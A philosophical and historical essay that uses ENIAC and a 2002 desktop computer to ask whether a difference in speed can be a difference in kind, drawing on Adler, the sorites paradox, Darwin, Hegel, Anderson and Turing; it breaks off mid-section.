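# Whether a difference in speed can be a difference in kind: ENIAC and the modern computer

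## The two machines and the question

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, was a calculating machine that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the United States Army between 1943 and 1945. Its vacuum tubes filled a large room, and once set up, it ran through long sequences of simple arithmetic without further help from a person. A modern laptop also runs through long sequences of simple operations, but it performs far more of them per second, so someone might call it just a faster ENIAC. An obvious reply is that a laptop can play a film as it arrives over the network, which ENIAC could not have done.

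The two sides appear to disagree about speed. One holds that the machines differ in degree, meaning that both have the same property and the laptop has more of it. The other holds that they differ in kind, meaning roughly that the laptop can do something ENIAC could not do at all. The machines also differ in many ways besides speed, and the film may depend on any of these differences.

### How ENIAC worked

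Adele Goldstine, a mathematician on the project, wrote the technical description in the University of Pennsylvania's *A Report on the ENIAC* (1946). The machine's central units were twenty accumulators, each of which held a signed ten-digit decimal number and could add another number to it. Each decimal place had a ring of ten electronic switches. Only one switch was on at a time, and its position represented the digit. Each incoming pulse moved the "on" state one step round the ring. To send a 7, an accumulator put seven pulses on the wire for that decimal place. The receiving ring stepped forward seven times and passed a carry to the ring on its left if the count went past nine. All ten places did this at the same time, and an eleventh wire carried the sign. To subtract, the machine added a complement. It sent minus 23,407 as 9,999,976,593 with a minus sign, and the carries then produced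 the right answer.

ENIAC's oscillator produced 100,000 pulses a second. One addition took twenty pulse times, or 200 microseconds, which makes 5,000 additions a second. Winegrad and Akera's *A Short History of the Second American Revolution* describes an early test in May 1944, when the engineers had finished only two accumulators. One accumulator sent the number five to the other a thousand times. This took just over a fifth of a second, as expected at 200 microseconds per addition, and the second accumulator then showed the correct total, 5,000.

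Accounts of the multiplication rate disagree badly. Winegrad and Akera give fourteen ten-digit multiplications a second, and other writers give several hundred. Goldstine's table of operation times settles the matter. Multiplying by a number of *p* digits took *p* + 4 addition times, so a ten-digit multiplier needed 14 of them:

14 × 200 microseconds = 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 multiplications a second.

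The stray "fourteen" is probably that count of addition times, mistaken for a rate, though this is a guess. Division and square roots were much slower, taking roughly 13 addition times per digit of the answer, which comes to about 38 ten-digit results a second.

ENIAC used punched cards for input and output. Reading an 80-digit card took about half a second, and punching one took about 0.6 seconds.

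ENIAC originally had no program in the sense of a written list of instructions. Operators set switches on each unit to fix what it would do when a pulse reached a particular socket. Then they connected the units with cables, so that the pulse each unit sent out when it finished would start the next one. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”*, remark that such a pulse carried a single message, "Go!" Goldstine gives the example of a table of squares. One accumulator holds *n* and another holds *n*², both starting at 1. The first sends its contents to the second twice, which adds 2*n*. Then both receive a 1 from a unit that stores constants. The second now holds *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)², and the first holds *n* + 1. A counting unit called the master programmer restarts the cycle 999 times and then stops.

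Richard Clippinger's Ballistic Research Laboratories report *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* (1948) credits the mathematician John von Neumann with suggesting, in the spring of 1947, a new way of running the machine. The operators wired ENIAC once to decode and carry out a fixed set of numbered instructions. They then entered each program by turning knobs on the function tables, three banks of ten-position switches designed to hold tables of numbers. According to Haigh and colleagues, ENIAC first ran code this way successfully on 12 April 1948. Its first real job was a simulation of nuclear chain reactions for Los Alamos, and the second version of the program had about 840 instructions. The change made programming far easier but arithmetic slower, with an addition now taking 1,200 microseconds, six times as long as before.

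### The figures side by side

The other machine is a Dell desktop from 2002. *Blazing Speed*, an online text by the owner of one, gives figures for its 1.8 gigahertz Pentium processor. The Dell is old, but a current computer would only widen the gap. It is fast enough for the example, since Morelli (1999), in teaching notes on Java, already lists streaming video among the uses of a 500 megahertz Pentium III.

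| | ENIAC as built | Dell desktop, 2002 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock signals per second | 100,000 | 1.8 billion | 18,000 |
| Basic operations per second | 5,000 additions | about 5 billion instructions | about 1 million |
| Multiplications per second | 357 | 1 billion | about 2.8 million |
| Divisions per second | about 38 | 40 million | about 1 million |
| Square roots per second | about 38 | 20 million | about 520,000 |

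The ratios are good to an order of magnitude at best because the operations do not match exactly: a Pentium instruction may do less than an ENIAC addition, or something else entirely. Even so, no single number describes how much faster the Dell is. Its clock ticks 18,000 times as often as ENIAC's. The rest of the million-fold gain in basic operations comes from design, so "the same machine, only faster" is slightly wrong even for plain arithmetic. ENIAC took twenty pulses to do an addition, while the Pentium completes nearly three instructions in one tick.

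Most of the table gives operation rates, the number of elementary steps, such as additions, that a machine performs per second. Speed can also mean latency, the delay before one result is ready, or throughput, the number of results produced in a given time. If a machine does one thing at a time, its throughput is the reciprocal of its latency. But an operator could have ENIAC's multiplier, divider and several accumulators working at once, which produced more results per second, although each ten-digit product still took 2.8 milliseconds. The Pentium also overlaps its work. *Blazing Speed* gives one nanosecond as the time for a multiplication, but that figure is the reciprocal of a rate of a billion per second, and a chip that handles several instructions at once may spend longer than that on each.

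The table of squares shows how much a machine's speed depends on where one measures it. Each cycle needs three addition times of arithmetic, so the accumulators could compute all the squares up to a million in about six tenths of a second. Punching each result on its own card would take ten minutes.

### Memory, cards and cables

The thousand-fold gap between calculating and punching suggests that the film example, taken literally, shows very little about speed. ENIAC took in at most 160 digits a second, or around 530 bits, and had no screen. Its accumulators could hold 200 digits that the machine itself could change, which Haigh and colleagues put at about 640 bits. A person had to set another 4,000 or so digits by hand, and the machine could only read those. Even if the accumulators had been a million times faster, with everything else unchanged, ENIAC would still have had no way to get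 a film in, nowhere to keep a single frame and nothing to show it on.

The two machines also differ in how they are programmed. Haigh and colleagues count 240 program controls on the original ENIAC's accumulators and 24 on its multiplier, each of the 24 defining one multiplication. A computation that needed more distinct steps than the machine had controls did not fit, however fast the machine ran. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* distinguishes "program-controlled" machines, which people set up by re-routing wires, from stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in memory.

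Like a modern computer, ENIAC as built could perform conditional branching, which means choosing the next step according to an earlier result. Goldstine's manual explains how to select a sequence by the size of a number, under the name "magnitude discrimination", and Haigh and colleagues list the same mechanism for the 1945 machine. Winegrad and Akera write that conditional branching was not part of ENIAC's original design, which may be true of the first plans.

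ENIAC's engineers seem to have worried more about memory than about speed. By Winegrad and Akera's account, much of the engineers' early discussion of a successor was about how to store more than twenty numbers. The machines that followed were often slower than ENIAC. EDSAC, which began work at Cambridge in 1949, is generally accepted by historians as the first full-scale stored-program computer. Haigh and colleagues give its addition time as 1,500 microseconds, more than seven times as long as the original ENIAC's. But EDSAC had about fourteen times as much writable memory, and it kept its instructions there. Any difference in kind between ENIAC and EDSAC therefore did not come from a higher operation rate.

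So the comparison has to be cleaned before it can test a claim about speed alone. The simplest way is to leave ENIAC out of it. Take the Dell, with its memory, disk, network connection, screen and video software, and slow the processor until it performs 5,000 operations a second. The other parts keep their own pace. Whatever this slowed computer can no longer do, it has lost through operation rate and nothing else. Nor is the procedure especially fanciful, because ENIAC's operators once did a mild version of it. In April 1948, with the Los Alamos simulation failing day after day, the physicist Nicholas Metropolis turned the clock down from 100 to 60 kilohertz. Haigh and colleagues report that the machine became reliable at once and finished the job within two weeks. (In that case the slower machine could do more, which is worth remembering when someone assumes that speed only ever adds abilities.)

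### Three questions in one

With speed isolated, the argument about the laptop still runs together three questions:

- Do the machines differ in kind?
- Do the tasks that the machines can perform differ in kind?
- Do the machines' effects on people differ in kind?

Anyone who calls the laptop a faster ENIAC is most likely comparing the machines themselves, both of which carry out one simple operation after another. The film example is about the tasks they can do. A machine can lose the ability to do a task without becoming a different kind of machine. The slowed Dell has all the same parts as before, yet at 5,000 operations a second it cannot keep up with a film. ENIAC's conversion in 1948, by contrast, completely changed how the machine was controlled, but it went on solving numerical problems, many of which it could have solved before. Historians have argued over whether to call the converted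 ENIAC a stored-program computer, and Haigh and colleagues decline to rule on it because nobody has ever agreed what the term means. Without an agreed definition, people can have the same facts and still be unable to settle whether ENIAC became a different kind of machine.

Tasks look easier to compare, because one can check whether a machine performs them. PBS's *That's My Theory* gives ENIAC's time for calculating the path of an artillery shell as 20 seconds, less than the shell needed to reach its target. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 30 seconds, in which case ENIAC would have finished first only on longer flights, and 12 hours for the same calculation on a desk calculator. Predicting where a shell will land before it lands takes the same arithmetic as working out the numbers the next day, so the two are different tasks only if the deadline counts as part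 of the task.

A ratio of speeds is a poor guide to how a machine affects people. In an interview that the broadcaster WGBH has put online, a speaker recalls why early observers doubted that the world needed many computers. They reasoned that in a week one machine like ENIAC would do about six months of work for every human computing installation in the United States, then stand idle until somebody thought of another problem. Their arithmetic may well have been right, but they treated the amount of work as fixed. According to Winegrad and Akera, by the time ENIAC was finished the Army already foresaw more uses for it than anyone had expected at the start.

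## What makes a difference one of kind

Whether the comparison is between machines, tasks or effects on people, the answer depends on what counts as a difference in kind. People use the phrase in at least five ways. Two things might differ in kind because:

- one has a property that the other lacks altogether
- there are no intermediate cases between them
- they work by different mechanisms
- one can do things that the other cannot
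- no amount of the lesser thing would equal the greater

These conditions often hold together, which is probably why few people separate them, but they come apart even in ordinary examples.

| | Ice and water | A run and a walk | A heap and a grain | A laptop and ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property the other lacks | Yes: ice is rigid | Yes: both feet leave the ground | Yes: a heap has sloping sides | Yes: a laptop has a screen |
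| No intermediate cases | Yes, at ordinary pressure | Mostly | No | No |
| Different mechanism | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Different abilities | Yes: ice bears a person's weight | Only if time matters | Yes: a heap can bury a coin | Yes: a laptop plays a film as it arrives |
| No amount of the lesser is enough | Depends on what one adds | No: enough walking covers any distance | No: enough grains make a heap | Depends on what one adds |

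### Testing the criteria

According to the American philosopher Mortimer Adler, two things differ in degree when both have a property and one has more of it, and in kind when only one has it. Adler's *Intellect* (2020), a reprint of one of his later texts, gives the example of two runways, which differ in degree because one is longer. Vertebrates and invertebrates differ in kind because only vertebrates have backbones. Adler thought one such property was enough for a difference in kind, and that further ones only make us more confident that there is one.

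But such properties are very easy to find. If one runway is 3,000 metres long and another is 2,000, the longer one has the property of exceeding 2,500 metres, which the shorter one lacks. By the same reasoning, every difference in degree would be a difference in kind. Economos (1968) raised a related worry in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation paper on Adler's work. By Adler's definitions, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and every physical object differs in kind from every other simply by being somewhere else. Economos thought that restricting which properties count could probably avoid the second result.

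One workable restriction is to count only properties that affect what happens and can be stated without naming an amount of the quantity in question. "Long enough for a loaded airliner to take off" qualifies, but "longer than 2,500 metres" does not, because it names a length. If the airliner needs 2,500 metres, one runway has the first property and the other lacks it. The aircraft determines that figure, not anyone's idea of what counts as long. So Adler's own example of a difference in degree also contains a difference in kind when an airliner has to use the runway. Being able to play a film as it arrives also qualifies. The political scientist Derek Beach draws a similar line in *Are Differences-of-Degree Compatible with Set-Theoretical Thinking?*, where a measure contains a difference in kind when different values on it have different causal properties, and a difference in degree when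 they have more or less of the same one.

The absence of intermediate cases is weaker evidence of a difference in kind than it seems. Each bit of slush is either ice or water, though the mixture looks like something in between. People can move between a walk and a run in an awkward bent-kneed jog, with one foot always touching the ground, though most people on a treadmill switch abruptly. Decades of other computers came between ENIAC and the laptop. If someone had destroyed them all, the laptop would be exactly what it is now, so a gap in the series can hardly be what makes the laptop a different kind of thing.

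By the test of mechanism, walking and running clearly differ in kind. A walker's body swings over a nearly straight leg like an upside-down pendulum, and the hips are highest in the middle of the step. A runner's leg bends and rebounds like a spring, so the hips are lowest there. For computers, the answer depends on the level of description. ENIAC counted pulses in decimal rings and a Pentium works in binary, but both switch electrical signals according to fixed rules. The slowed Dell works the same way at every level as it did at full speed. So if a difference in kind requires a different mechanism, then by definition speed alone can never produce one.

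What a computer can do depends on how much time and memory it has. With unlimited amounts of both, any general-purpose computer can compute whatever another can, a property called universality. The slowed machine therefore loses an ability only if it must finish by a deadline.

The same goes for the idea that no amount of the lesser could equal the greater. In *Difference of Degree and Difference of Kind in Philosophical Thought*, Cecere discusses a children's philosophy novel in which a teacher contrasts three girls' heights, which differ in degree, with height and weight, which need different types of measurement. No number of kilograms makes a metre. Some moral philosophers make a comparable claim about suffering. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, one can hold that a single instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of wholly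 bearable discomfort. With physical things, the claim depends on which quantity changes. Adding more liquid water never makes ice, but removing enough heat does. Similarly, running a slow computer for more hours will not deliver a film on time, whereas performing more operations per second will.

### Adler's classification

Adler was trying to establish how human beings differ from other animals. Adler (1967), in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, a book that grew out of lectures at the University of Chicago, set ordinary differences in degree apart from three sorts of difference in kind:

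- An **apparent difference in kind**: a difference in degree that looks like more because the gap is wide and the intermediate cases happen to be missing.
- A **superficial difference in kind**: one thing has a property that the other really lacks, but a threshold in some underlying quantity explains why.
- A **radical difference in kind**: one thing has a property that the other lacks, and no such threshold is enough to explain it.

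Adler illustrated an apparent difference in kind with a rainbow in the first lecture, *The continuity of nature, part 1* (1966). If someone blacks out several bands of the spectrum, the remaining colours look like separate kinds, but they run into one another again when the black bands are removed. A real difference in kind allows no intermediate, because a thing either has the property or does not.

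Ice and water are the standard example of a superficial difference in kind. In the words that Economos quotes from the book, one degree lies "above and the other is below a critical threshold". Economos puts the definition into symbols. Suppose *x* has an underlying quantity to degree *a*, *y* has it to degree *b*, and the threshold is *c*. If *a* ≥ *c* > *b*, and this explains why *x* has a further property *Q* and *y* does not, then *x* and *y* differ superficially in kind. For water, the underlying quantity is molecular motion and *Q* is flowing. "Superficial" here means that the cause lies beneath the surface, not that the difference is unimportant.

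The computer fits this definition well when only speed differs. Let *a* be the 5 billion operations a second of the Dell at full speed and *b* the 5,000 of the same Dell slowed down. *Q* is the ability to play a film as it arrives, and *c* is the rate the film requires. The full-speed machine has *Q*, the slowed one lacks it, and the operation rate explains why, so this is a superficial difference in kind. The full-speed machine can do something new, and the explanation is merely that it is faster, so people who make these two claims don't disagree on this point.

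The difference between the real ENIAC and a real laptop is harder to classify, because the laptop has a screen, which is not a larger amount of anything ENIAC had. In *Intellect*, Adler calls a difference radical if it arises from something in one thing's constitution that is absent from the other's. By that definition the screen would make the difference radical, though a part that can be unplugged seems too minor to count. Adler was thinking of the possibility that human conceptual thought needs an immaterial power. He admitted that he could not give a safe example of a radical difference from anywhere else in nature, and he suspected that someone would always find an underlying difference in degree.

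A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* in November 1968 also attacked the classification, objecting that Adler spent most of the book on whether the human difference was superficial or radical and hardly asked whether it was real. The reviewer argued that intermediate cases are at least conceivable, since explorers might find a lost tribe of Neanderthals with the abilities of fairly bright four-year-olds. If intermediates only have to be conceivable, the human difference is only apparent.

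The same objection applies to the film, since a computer that is slightly too slow might play most of the frames and skip the rest. That counts as an intermediate case if the task is to play the film well enough to enjoy, but not if the task is to play every frame on time, which a computer either does or doesn't do. So anyone who claims a difference in kind should describe the property precisely enough for others to check whether it comes in degrees.

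### Does a continuous path rule out a difference in kind?

Many people feel that if one thing can turn into another by small steps, the two cannot really differ in kind. Applied to computers, the argument has three premises:

1. A series of machines connects the slowed computer to the full-speed one, and each machine is only slightly faster than the one before.
2. A slight increase in speed never turns a machine into a different kind of machine.
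3. If each machine is of the same kind as its neighbour, then the first is of the same kind as the last.

It follows that the slow and the fast computers are of the same kind. The first premise is true. Going from 5,000 to 5 billion operations a second takes about 1,390 increases of 1 percent each, and an engineer could in principle build every machine in the series. The third is hard to deny, at least if "the same kind" means sharing some definite property.

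Something must be wrong with this form of argument, because it also leads to the absurd conclusion that there are no heaps. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap never makes it a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap.

Philosophers are mostly suspicious of the premise about single steps, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Some say there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, so one particular grain does make a heap. Others say "heap" has many acceptable boundaries, and for each one some grain makes the difference. A third answer is that truth comes in degrees. Suppose a collection of *n* grains is a heap to degree *n*/10,000, until it reaches 10,000 grains and is a heap without qualification. Each grain then changes the degree by one ten-thousandth.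 "One grain makes no difference" is almost true at every step, but over 10,000 steps the small errors add up to the whole difference between no heap and a heap.

The premise is appealing partly because of a change in wording. *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* points out that vague words generally have a plain form, such as "fast", which appears at the beginning and end of the argument, and a comparative form, such as "faster", which is used in the steps between. "Faster" can be exact where "fast" is vague. Wright (1987), in *Further Reflections on the Sorites Paradox*, argues that people accept step premises for several different reasons, so a single diagnosis may not suit every case. Wright also thinks that the common conviction that the paradox affects all vague expressions rests on confused reasoning.

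The film case is easier to settle than the heap, because anyone can test it. If a computer is sped up by 1 percent at a time, at some step it begins to keep up with the film. A machine that is 1 percent too slow falls another 36 seconds behind every hour, while one at or above the required rate doesn't fall behind. (Real films need more computing in some scenes than in others, so the boundary may be a narrow band of speeds.) The step premise is therefore false if "kind of machine" means a machine that can or cannot keep up.

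Two states can be connected by a smooth path and still have a sharp boundary between them. At ordinary pressure, liquid water boils at 100°C and expands more than a thousandfold as it turns to steam. Above about 374°C and 218 atmospheres, liquid and steam are no longer distinct. Someone could therefore turn cold water into steam without boiling it, by compressing it, heating it beyond that point, letting it expand and then cooling it a little. Liquid and steam can fairly be described as differing only in degree, for instance in density, but that description does not explain why the densities in between are missing at ordinary pressure.

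In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Ruth Chang examines a related argument that is harder to answer. Derek Parfit imagined a series of populations in which each is larger than the last and its members have slightly worse lives, yet each seems better overall than the one before. If "better than" carries over from step to step, the best outcome is an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Each step is supposed to be an improvement in its own right, so a critic has to find fault with a particular comparison or with the way the comparisons combine. The steps in the argument about computers have no such independent support, because they rest on the claim that a small change makes no difference.

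A continuous path defeats any argument for a difference in kind that relies on missing intermediates. If the boundary is vague, the path also shows that where exactly to draw it is partly a matter of choice. It gives some reason to doubt claims of a radical difference, since a series of small changes in one quantity is where one would look for a threshold. But it does not rule out a radical difference by itself, because, as Economos notes, a continuous quantity might be necessary for a new property without being enough to explain it.

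### Darwin and the human mind

The best-known dispute over degree and kind concerns human and animal minds. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference between the two, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". His theory required this, because it explained new species by the slow accumulation of slight variations. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested in 1863 that nature might have crossed the space between animal intelligence and human reason in one leap, in a sentence that Darwin said made him groan.

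Adler's *The continuity of nature, part 2* reconstructs Darwin's argument. Darwin made no use of the few early human skulls then known, so he compared the behaviour of living people with that of living animals. He granted that only humans have articulate speech, but he pointed to the beginnings of communication in other species. Critics replied that language requires general concepts, which animals lack. Darwin answered that animals have them too, at least in rudimentary form. If they do, the difference is one of degree by the most basic criterion, because both humans and animals have the property.

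Darwin also met the problem of the heap. He wrote that in a series of forms passing by tiny steps from an ape-like creature to modern humans, it would be impossible to fix a definite point at which to start using the word "man", and that this mattered very little. He was right that the boundary would be vague, but the two ends could still differ in kind, so his case has to rest on comparing their abilities.

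Adler noticed that Darwin could have accepted speech as a real difference in kind and attributed it to a threshold in the size and complexity of the brain. That would have been compatible with gradual evolution, since only a radical difference would break the continuity of nature. Adler thought Darwin avoided this explanation because nobody in 1871 could have shown that such a difference was merely superficial. Later anthropologists were in a better position to do so, and Adler's *Man and brute, part 1* describes them as treating brain size as a continuous quantity, with a threshold above which typically human behaviour first appears.

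Adler suspected that the difference was radical. Experimenters had trained chimpanzees to use several hundred symbols, but in *Intellect* he objected that the animals named only things they had perceived, and that no older chimpanzee ever passed the symbols on to a younger one. The second claim has not held up well. Roger Fouts and colleagues reported in the 1980s that Loulis, a young chimpanzee, had learned signs from other chimpanzees. Although this does not mean that chimpanzees have human language, it shows that it is risky to base a difference in kind on a claim that something never happens, since one observed case is enough to show that an animal has less of an ability rather than none.

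According to *The New York Review of Books*, Adler staked his view on the prediction that nobody would build a machine able to converse with people as they converse with one another. He deserves credit for naming a test. Language models now come close enough to passing it that his supporters would have to explain why they don't count. The reviewer foresaw that a believer in an immaterial mind could respond by saying engineers had discovered the material conditions under which God supplies a soul. Because that reply was available, the test could never have forced anyone to give up the belief.

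### When more becomes different

An old and more general claim is that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in quality. Marxist philosophers used it to reconcile real differences in kind with a continuous natural world. Adler remarked that this works only if scientific evidence shows that there are thresholds at which quality changes. The claim has taken several forms since the early nineteenth century, some much easier to test than others.

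The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave the classic statement of the idea that a change in quantity can become a change in kind. In *Science of Logic*, he uses "measure" for the connection between what a thing is and how much of something it has. Hibben (1902), in *Hegel's Logic*, gives the example of an animal species, whose general size is closely tied to the sort of animal it is. A quantity can vary within limits without changing what the thing is, but beyond those limits the thing becomes something else. Hegel pictured a line of gradual change interrupted by nodes at which the quality alters. In a passage that Burbidge (1997) quotes in *On rupture, closure and dialectic*, he rejects the maxim that nature makes no leaps, and points out that cooling water does not harden little by little. Hegel also discussed the heap and the man who loses his hair one strand at a time. He thought that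 people overlook changes in quantity because each seems harmless, and are then surprised by the result.

If Hegel meant that every quantity has such nodes, molten glass is a counterexample, because it hardens gradually as it cools, from a runny liquid through a toffee-like state to a solid, with no definite freezing point. If he meant only that some quantities have them, he was right, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would prove him wrong. The doctrine also doesn't predict where a node lies. People had to use thermometers to learn the freezing point of water. McTaggart (1910), in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic*, called Hegel's entire treatment of measure invalid for a different reason, which was that Hegel had no right to the conception with which it begins.

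Friedrich Engels turned the idea into a law covering both nature and society. *Anti-Dühring*, his polemic of the late 1870s against the philosopher Eugen Dühring, supports the law with varied examples. Besides water, it cites the organic acids, where each addition of one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms produces a new substance. It also cites Napoleon, who remarked that two Mamelukes, the skilled horsemen of Egypt, could beat three Frenchmen, and that a hundred of each were equally matched. But 300 Frenchmen could generally beat 300 Mamelukes, and 1,000 Frenchmen always beat 1,500 Mamelukes, because the French fought with better discipline.

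These examples have less in common than Engels suggested. The acids do not involve a threshold. Each is a distinct substance, but their boiling points rise fairly steadily, from about 101°C for formic acid to 118°C for acetic acid and 141°C for propionic acid. The cavalry example is more promising because it puts the crossover at a specific size, around a hundred riders a side. Battles in which the Mamelukes kept their advantage at every size would have refuted it. But a general estimated that figure from experience rather than calculating it, and the law can't be used to calculate the crossover for any other two armies.

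In "More Is Different", a 1972 article in *Science*, the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws. But he denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave, which often requires new concepts. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The pyramid turns itself inside out tens of billions of times a second, so over any ordinary stretch of time it spends equal time in both forms. Heavier pyramids flip much more slowly, and a sugar molecule from a living thing keeps its left- or right-handed shape for as long as anyone could watch. The same laws apply equally to both forms, but the large molecule stays in one of them, which physicists call broken symmetry.

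Parts of Anderson's case can be tested. Physicists can calculate how fast a molecule should flip and then measure it, and if heavy molecules flipped as readily as ammonia, the example would fail. They can also predict how heavy a molecule must be to keep its shape for a second or a year, although someone has to choose the length of time first. The broader claim about new concepts is harder to refute, because that would take a routine method for deriving the behaviour of large systems from the basic laws, and people might still argue over what counts as routine. Economos had already raised a related doubt. A single molecule has no temperature, as a gas does, partly because nobody has defined temperature for a single molecule, so some of the novelty may come from our vocabulary.

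Anderson's argument is also hard to apply to speed in computers, because by "more" he means more parts, and speeding up a computer adds none. The argument may well bear on the comparison between the Dell and ENIAC, since the Dell's processor contains tens of millions of transistors and ENIAC had roughly 18,000 vacuum tubes. Anderson ended the article with an old joke in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money. The joke suits the laptop rather well, because Hemingway's answer is true and explains most of the difference Fitzgerald noticed.

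Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, offered the rule of thumb that a tenfold change generally produces fundamentally new effects. For example, people walk at about 4 miles an hour, drive at about 40 and fly at about 400, and each increase changed where they could live, work and trade. By this rule, the millionfold gap between ENIAC and the Dell should include six rounds of new effects.

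The rule does not hold as a law, because it puts a threshold at every tenfold change in any quantity, and real thresholds depend on the particular case. Ice at −1°C melts if its temperature rises by two degrees, which is a change of less than 1 percent on the absolute scale. Computing ten times as many digits of pi gives more digits and perhaps nothing else. New effects also need not come from speed, since the conversion of 1948 made ENIAC's additions six times slower but the machine far more useful. And "fundamentally new" is so loose that a determined supporter could find something to fit it after almost any tenfold change. The rule is still useful as advice to engineers, who tend to plan for a faster version of what they already do.

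The change from walking to running is an example of a better prediction. A walker's body swings in an arc over a straight leg. At speed *v*, with a leg of length *L*, staying on the arc requires a downward acceleration of *v*²/*L*. Only gravity, *g*, can supply this, because a foot cannot pull on the ground, so this way of walking is possible only while *v*² ≤ *gL*. For a leg of 0.9 metres, the limit is about 3 metres a second on Earth and about 1.2 on the Moon. Most people start running at roughly 2 metres a second, so the formula gives an upper limit and something else, perhaps effort, triggers the change. Race walkers exceed 4 metres a second by rolling their hips, which flattens the arc and so reduces the downward acceleration they need.

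## The argument that speed changes nothing in principle

A walker who speeds up eventually has to run, but a computer that speeds up has no gait to change. It carries out the same steps in the same order and finishes them sooner. So it is tempting to conclude that speed, however useful, could never make a computer a different kind of machine. The argument has three premises:

1. ENIAC and a laptop can both follow any step-by-step procedure.
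2. What a machine can compute does not depend on how long each step takes.
3. Machines that can compute the same things are machines of the same kind.

It follows that ENIAC and the laptop are the same kind of machine and that their speeds differ only in degree. This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about tiny increases in speed because it relies on universality, a mathematical fact about computers, rather than on a vague word.

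### How one machine imitates another

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins his explanation of universality with a very small machine. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp is on whenever the wheel is in the third of its three positions. A short table describes everything the machine can do:

| Position now | 1 | 2 | 3 |
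|---|---|---|---|
| Next position if the lever is free | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Next position if the lever holds the wheel | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

ENIAC could have imitated this machine without a wheel. One accumulator would hold the number 1, 2 or 3. If the lever was free, ENIAC would add 1, and if that made 4, it would go back to 1. If the lever was holding the wheel, ENIAC would leave the number unchanged. Suppose the wheel starts in position 1, and the lever is free for two clicks, holds for one and is then free again. The wheel goes to 2, 3, 3 and 1, and so does the number in the accumulator. Someone who saw only the lamp signals (off, on, on, off) could not tell which machine had produced them.

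Turing claims more generally that a digital computer can imitate any machine that jumps from one definite state to another. The computer stores the other machine's current state and the rules for what follows each state. It finds the rule that applies, records the new state and repeats. To imitate a different machine, it needs different rules but no new parts. Nobody could list all the states of a large machine, and Turing put the number for the computer then working at Manchester at about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰. But a rule like "add these two numbers" covers an enormous number of states, so the instructions can still be short.

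ENIAC's conversion in 1948 was a real case of imitation, since the rewired machine behaved like one built to follow numbered instructions, though it added more slowly than before. Imitation usually slows a computer in this way, because the computer has to determine what the other machine would do before doing it.

### Turing's exception for speed

Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", engineers don't need a separate machine for each type of calculation, and that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. He evidently meant the condition about speed, because he set similar ones elsewhere in the paper. He wrote that a computer could mimic another machine if it worked fast enough and had enough storage. He made the same two provisos about the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never completed.

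The wheel and lamp show why he needed the condition. Suppose a person imitates the wheel with pencil and paper and takes ten seconds over each click. The person lists the lamp signals correctly, but the real lamp comes on every three seconds and the one on paper every thirty. Imitation preserves the order of events but not their timing. That is fine for someone who wants to know where the wheel will be after a thousand clicks, but useless to someone waiting for the lamp as a signal to act.

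Given enough memory, ENIAC and the laptop can each imitate the other if timing is ignored. But when timing matters, only the laptop can imitate the other machine, because it can pause between steps to match ENIAC's speed, while ENIAC can't run fast enough to match the laptop's.

Turing's own test of machine intelligence depends on timing. In his imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of getting it right after five minutes. A computer that took a year over each reply would fail, even if every reply was perfect. Answering too fast could also give a machine away. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player pauses for about thirty seconds before adding two five-digit numbers. (The answer is also wrong by 100,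 as a person's might be.)

Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so Turing guessed that computers were fast enough and that the main problem was writing the program. He treated speed as a requirement that computers already met, rather than as irrelevant.

### ENIAC with an endless supply of cards

The real ENIAC could not follow every step-by-step procedure, because it had too little memory. To imitate another machine, a computer must have room to record that machine's state. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the number of binary digits needed to record its state, which is about 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 for the Manchester computer. ENIAC's accumulators held fewer than 700 binary digits, too few to record even one state of the Manchester machine.

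A defender of the argument would reply that ENIAC could use outside storage. It could punch numbers on cards, and an operator could carry the cards back to the reader. Turing likewise imagined computers with an unlimited store, which people extend as needed. An 80-digit card holds about 266 bits, so one state of the Manchester computer would fit on roughly 620 cards. ENIAC could not jump to a card in the middle, so imitating a single instruction might mean reading and punching the whole pack, which would take about eleven minutes.

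With an unlimited stock of cards and a tireless operator, ENIAC becomes universal, at least in its converted form. The laptop needs similar help because its memory is also finite. So the argument is about two idealised machines, and idealising them removes most of the differences that people were arguing about.

Extra storage also helps a slow machine only if the machine has time to use it. If each operation reads one stored number, a computer that performs 5,000 operations a second can read at most 18 million numbers in an hour, however many it stores. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) compares this to owning a large factory. The owner could make many things there in ten years, but could not even visit every workstation in one hour.

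### What "can compute" leaves out

Theorists say that a machine can compute something if it reaches the answer after some finite number of steps. What a machine can compute does not depend on its speed, but only because this definition leaves out how long each step takes.

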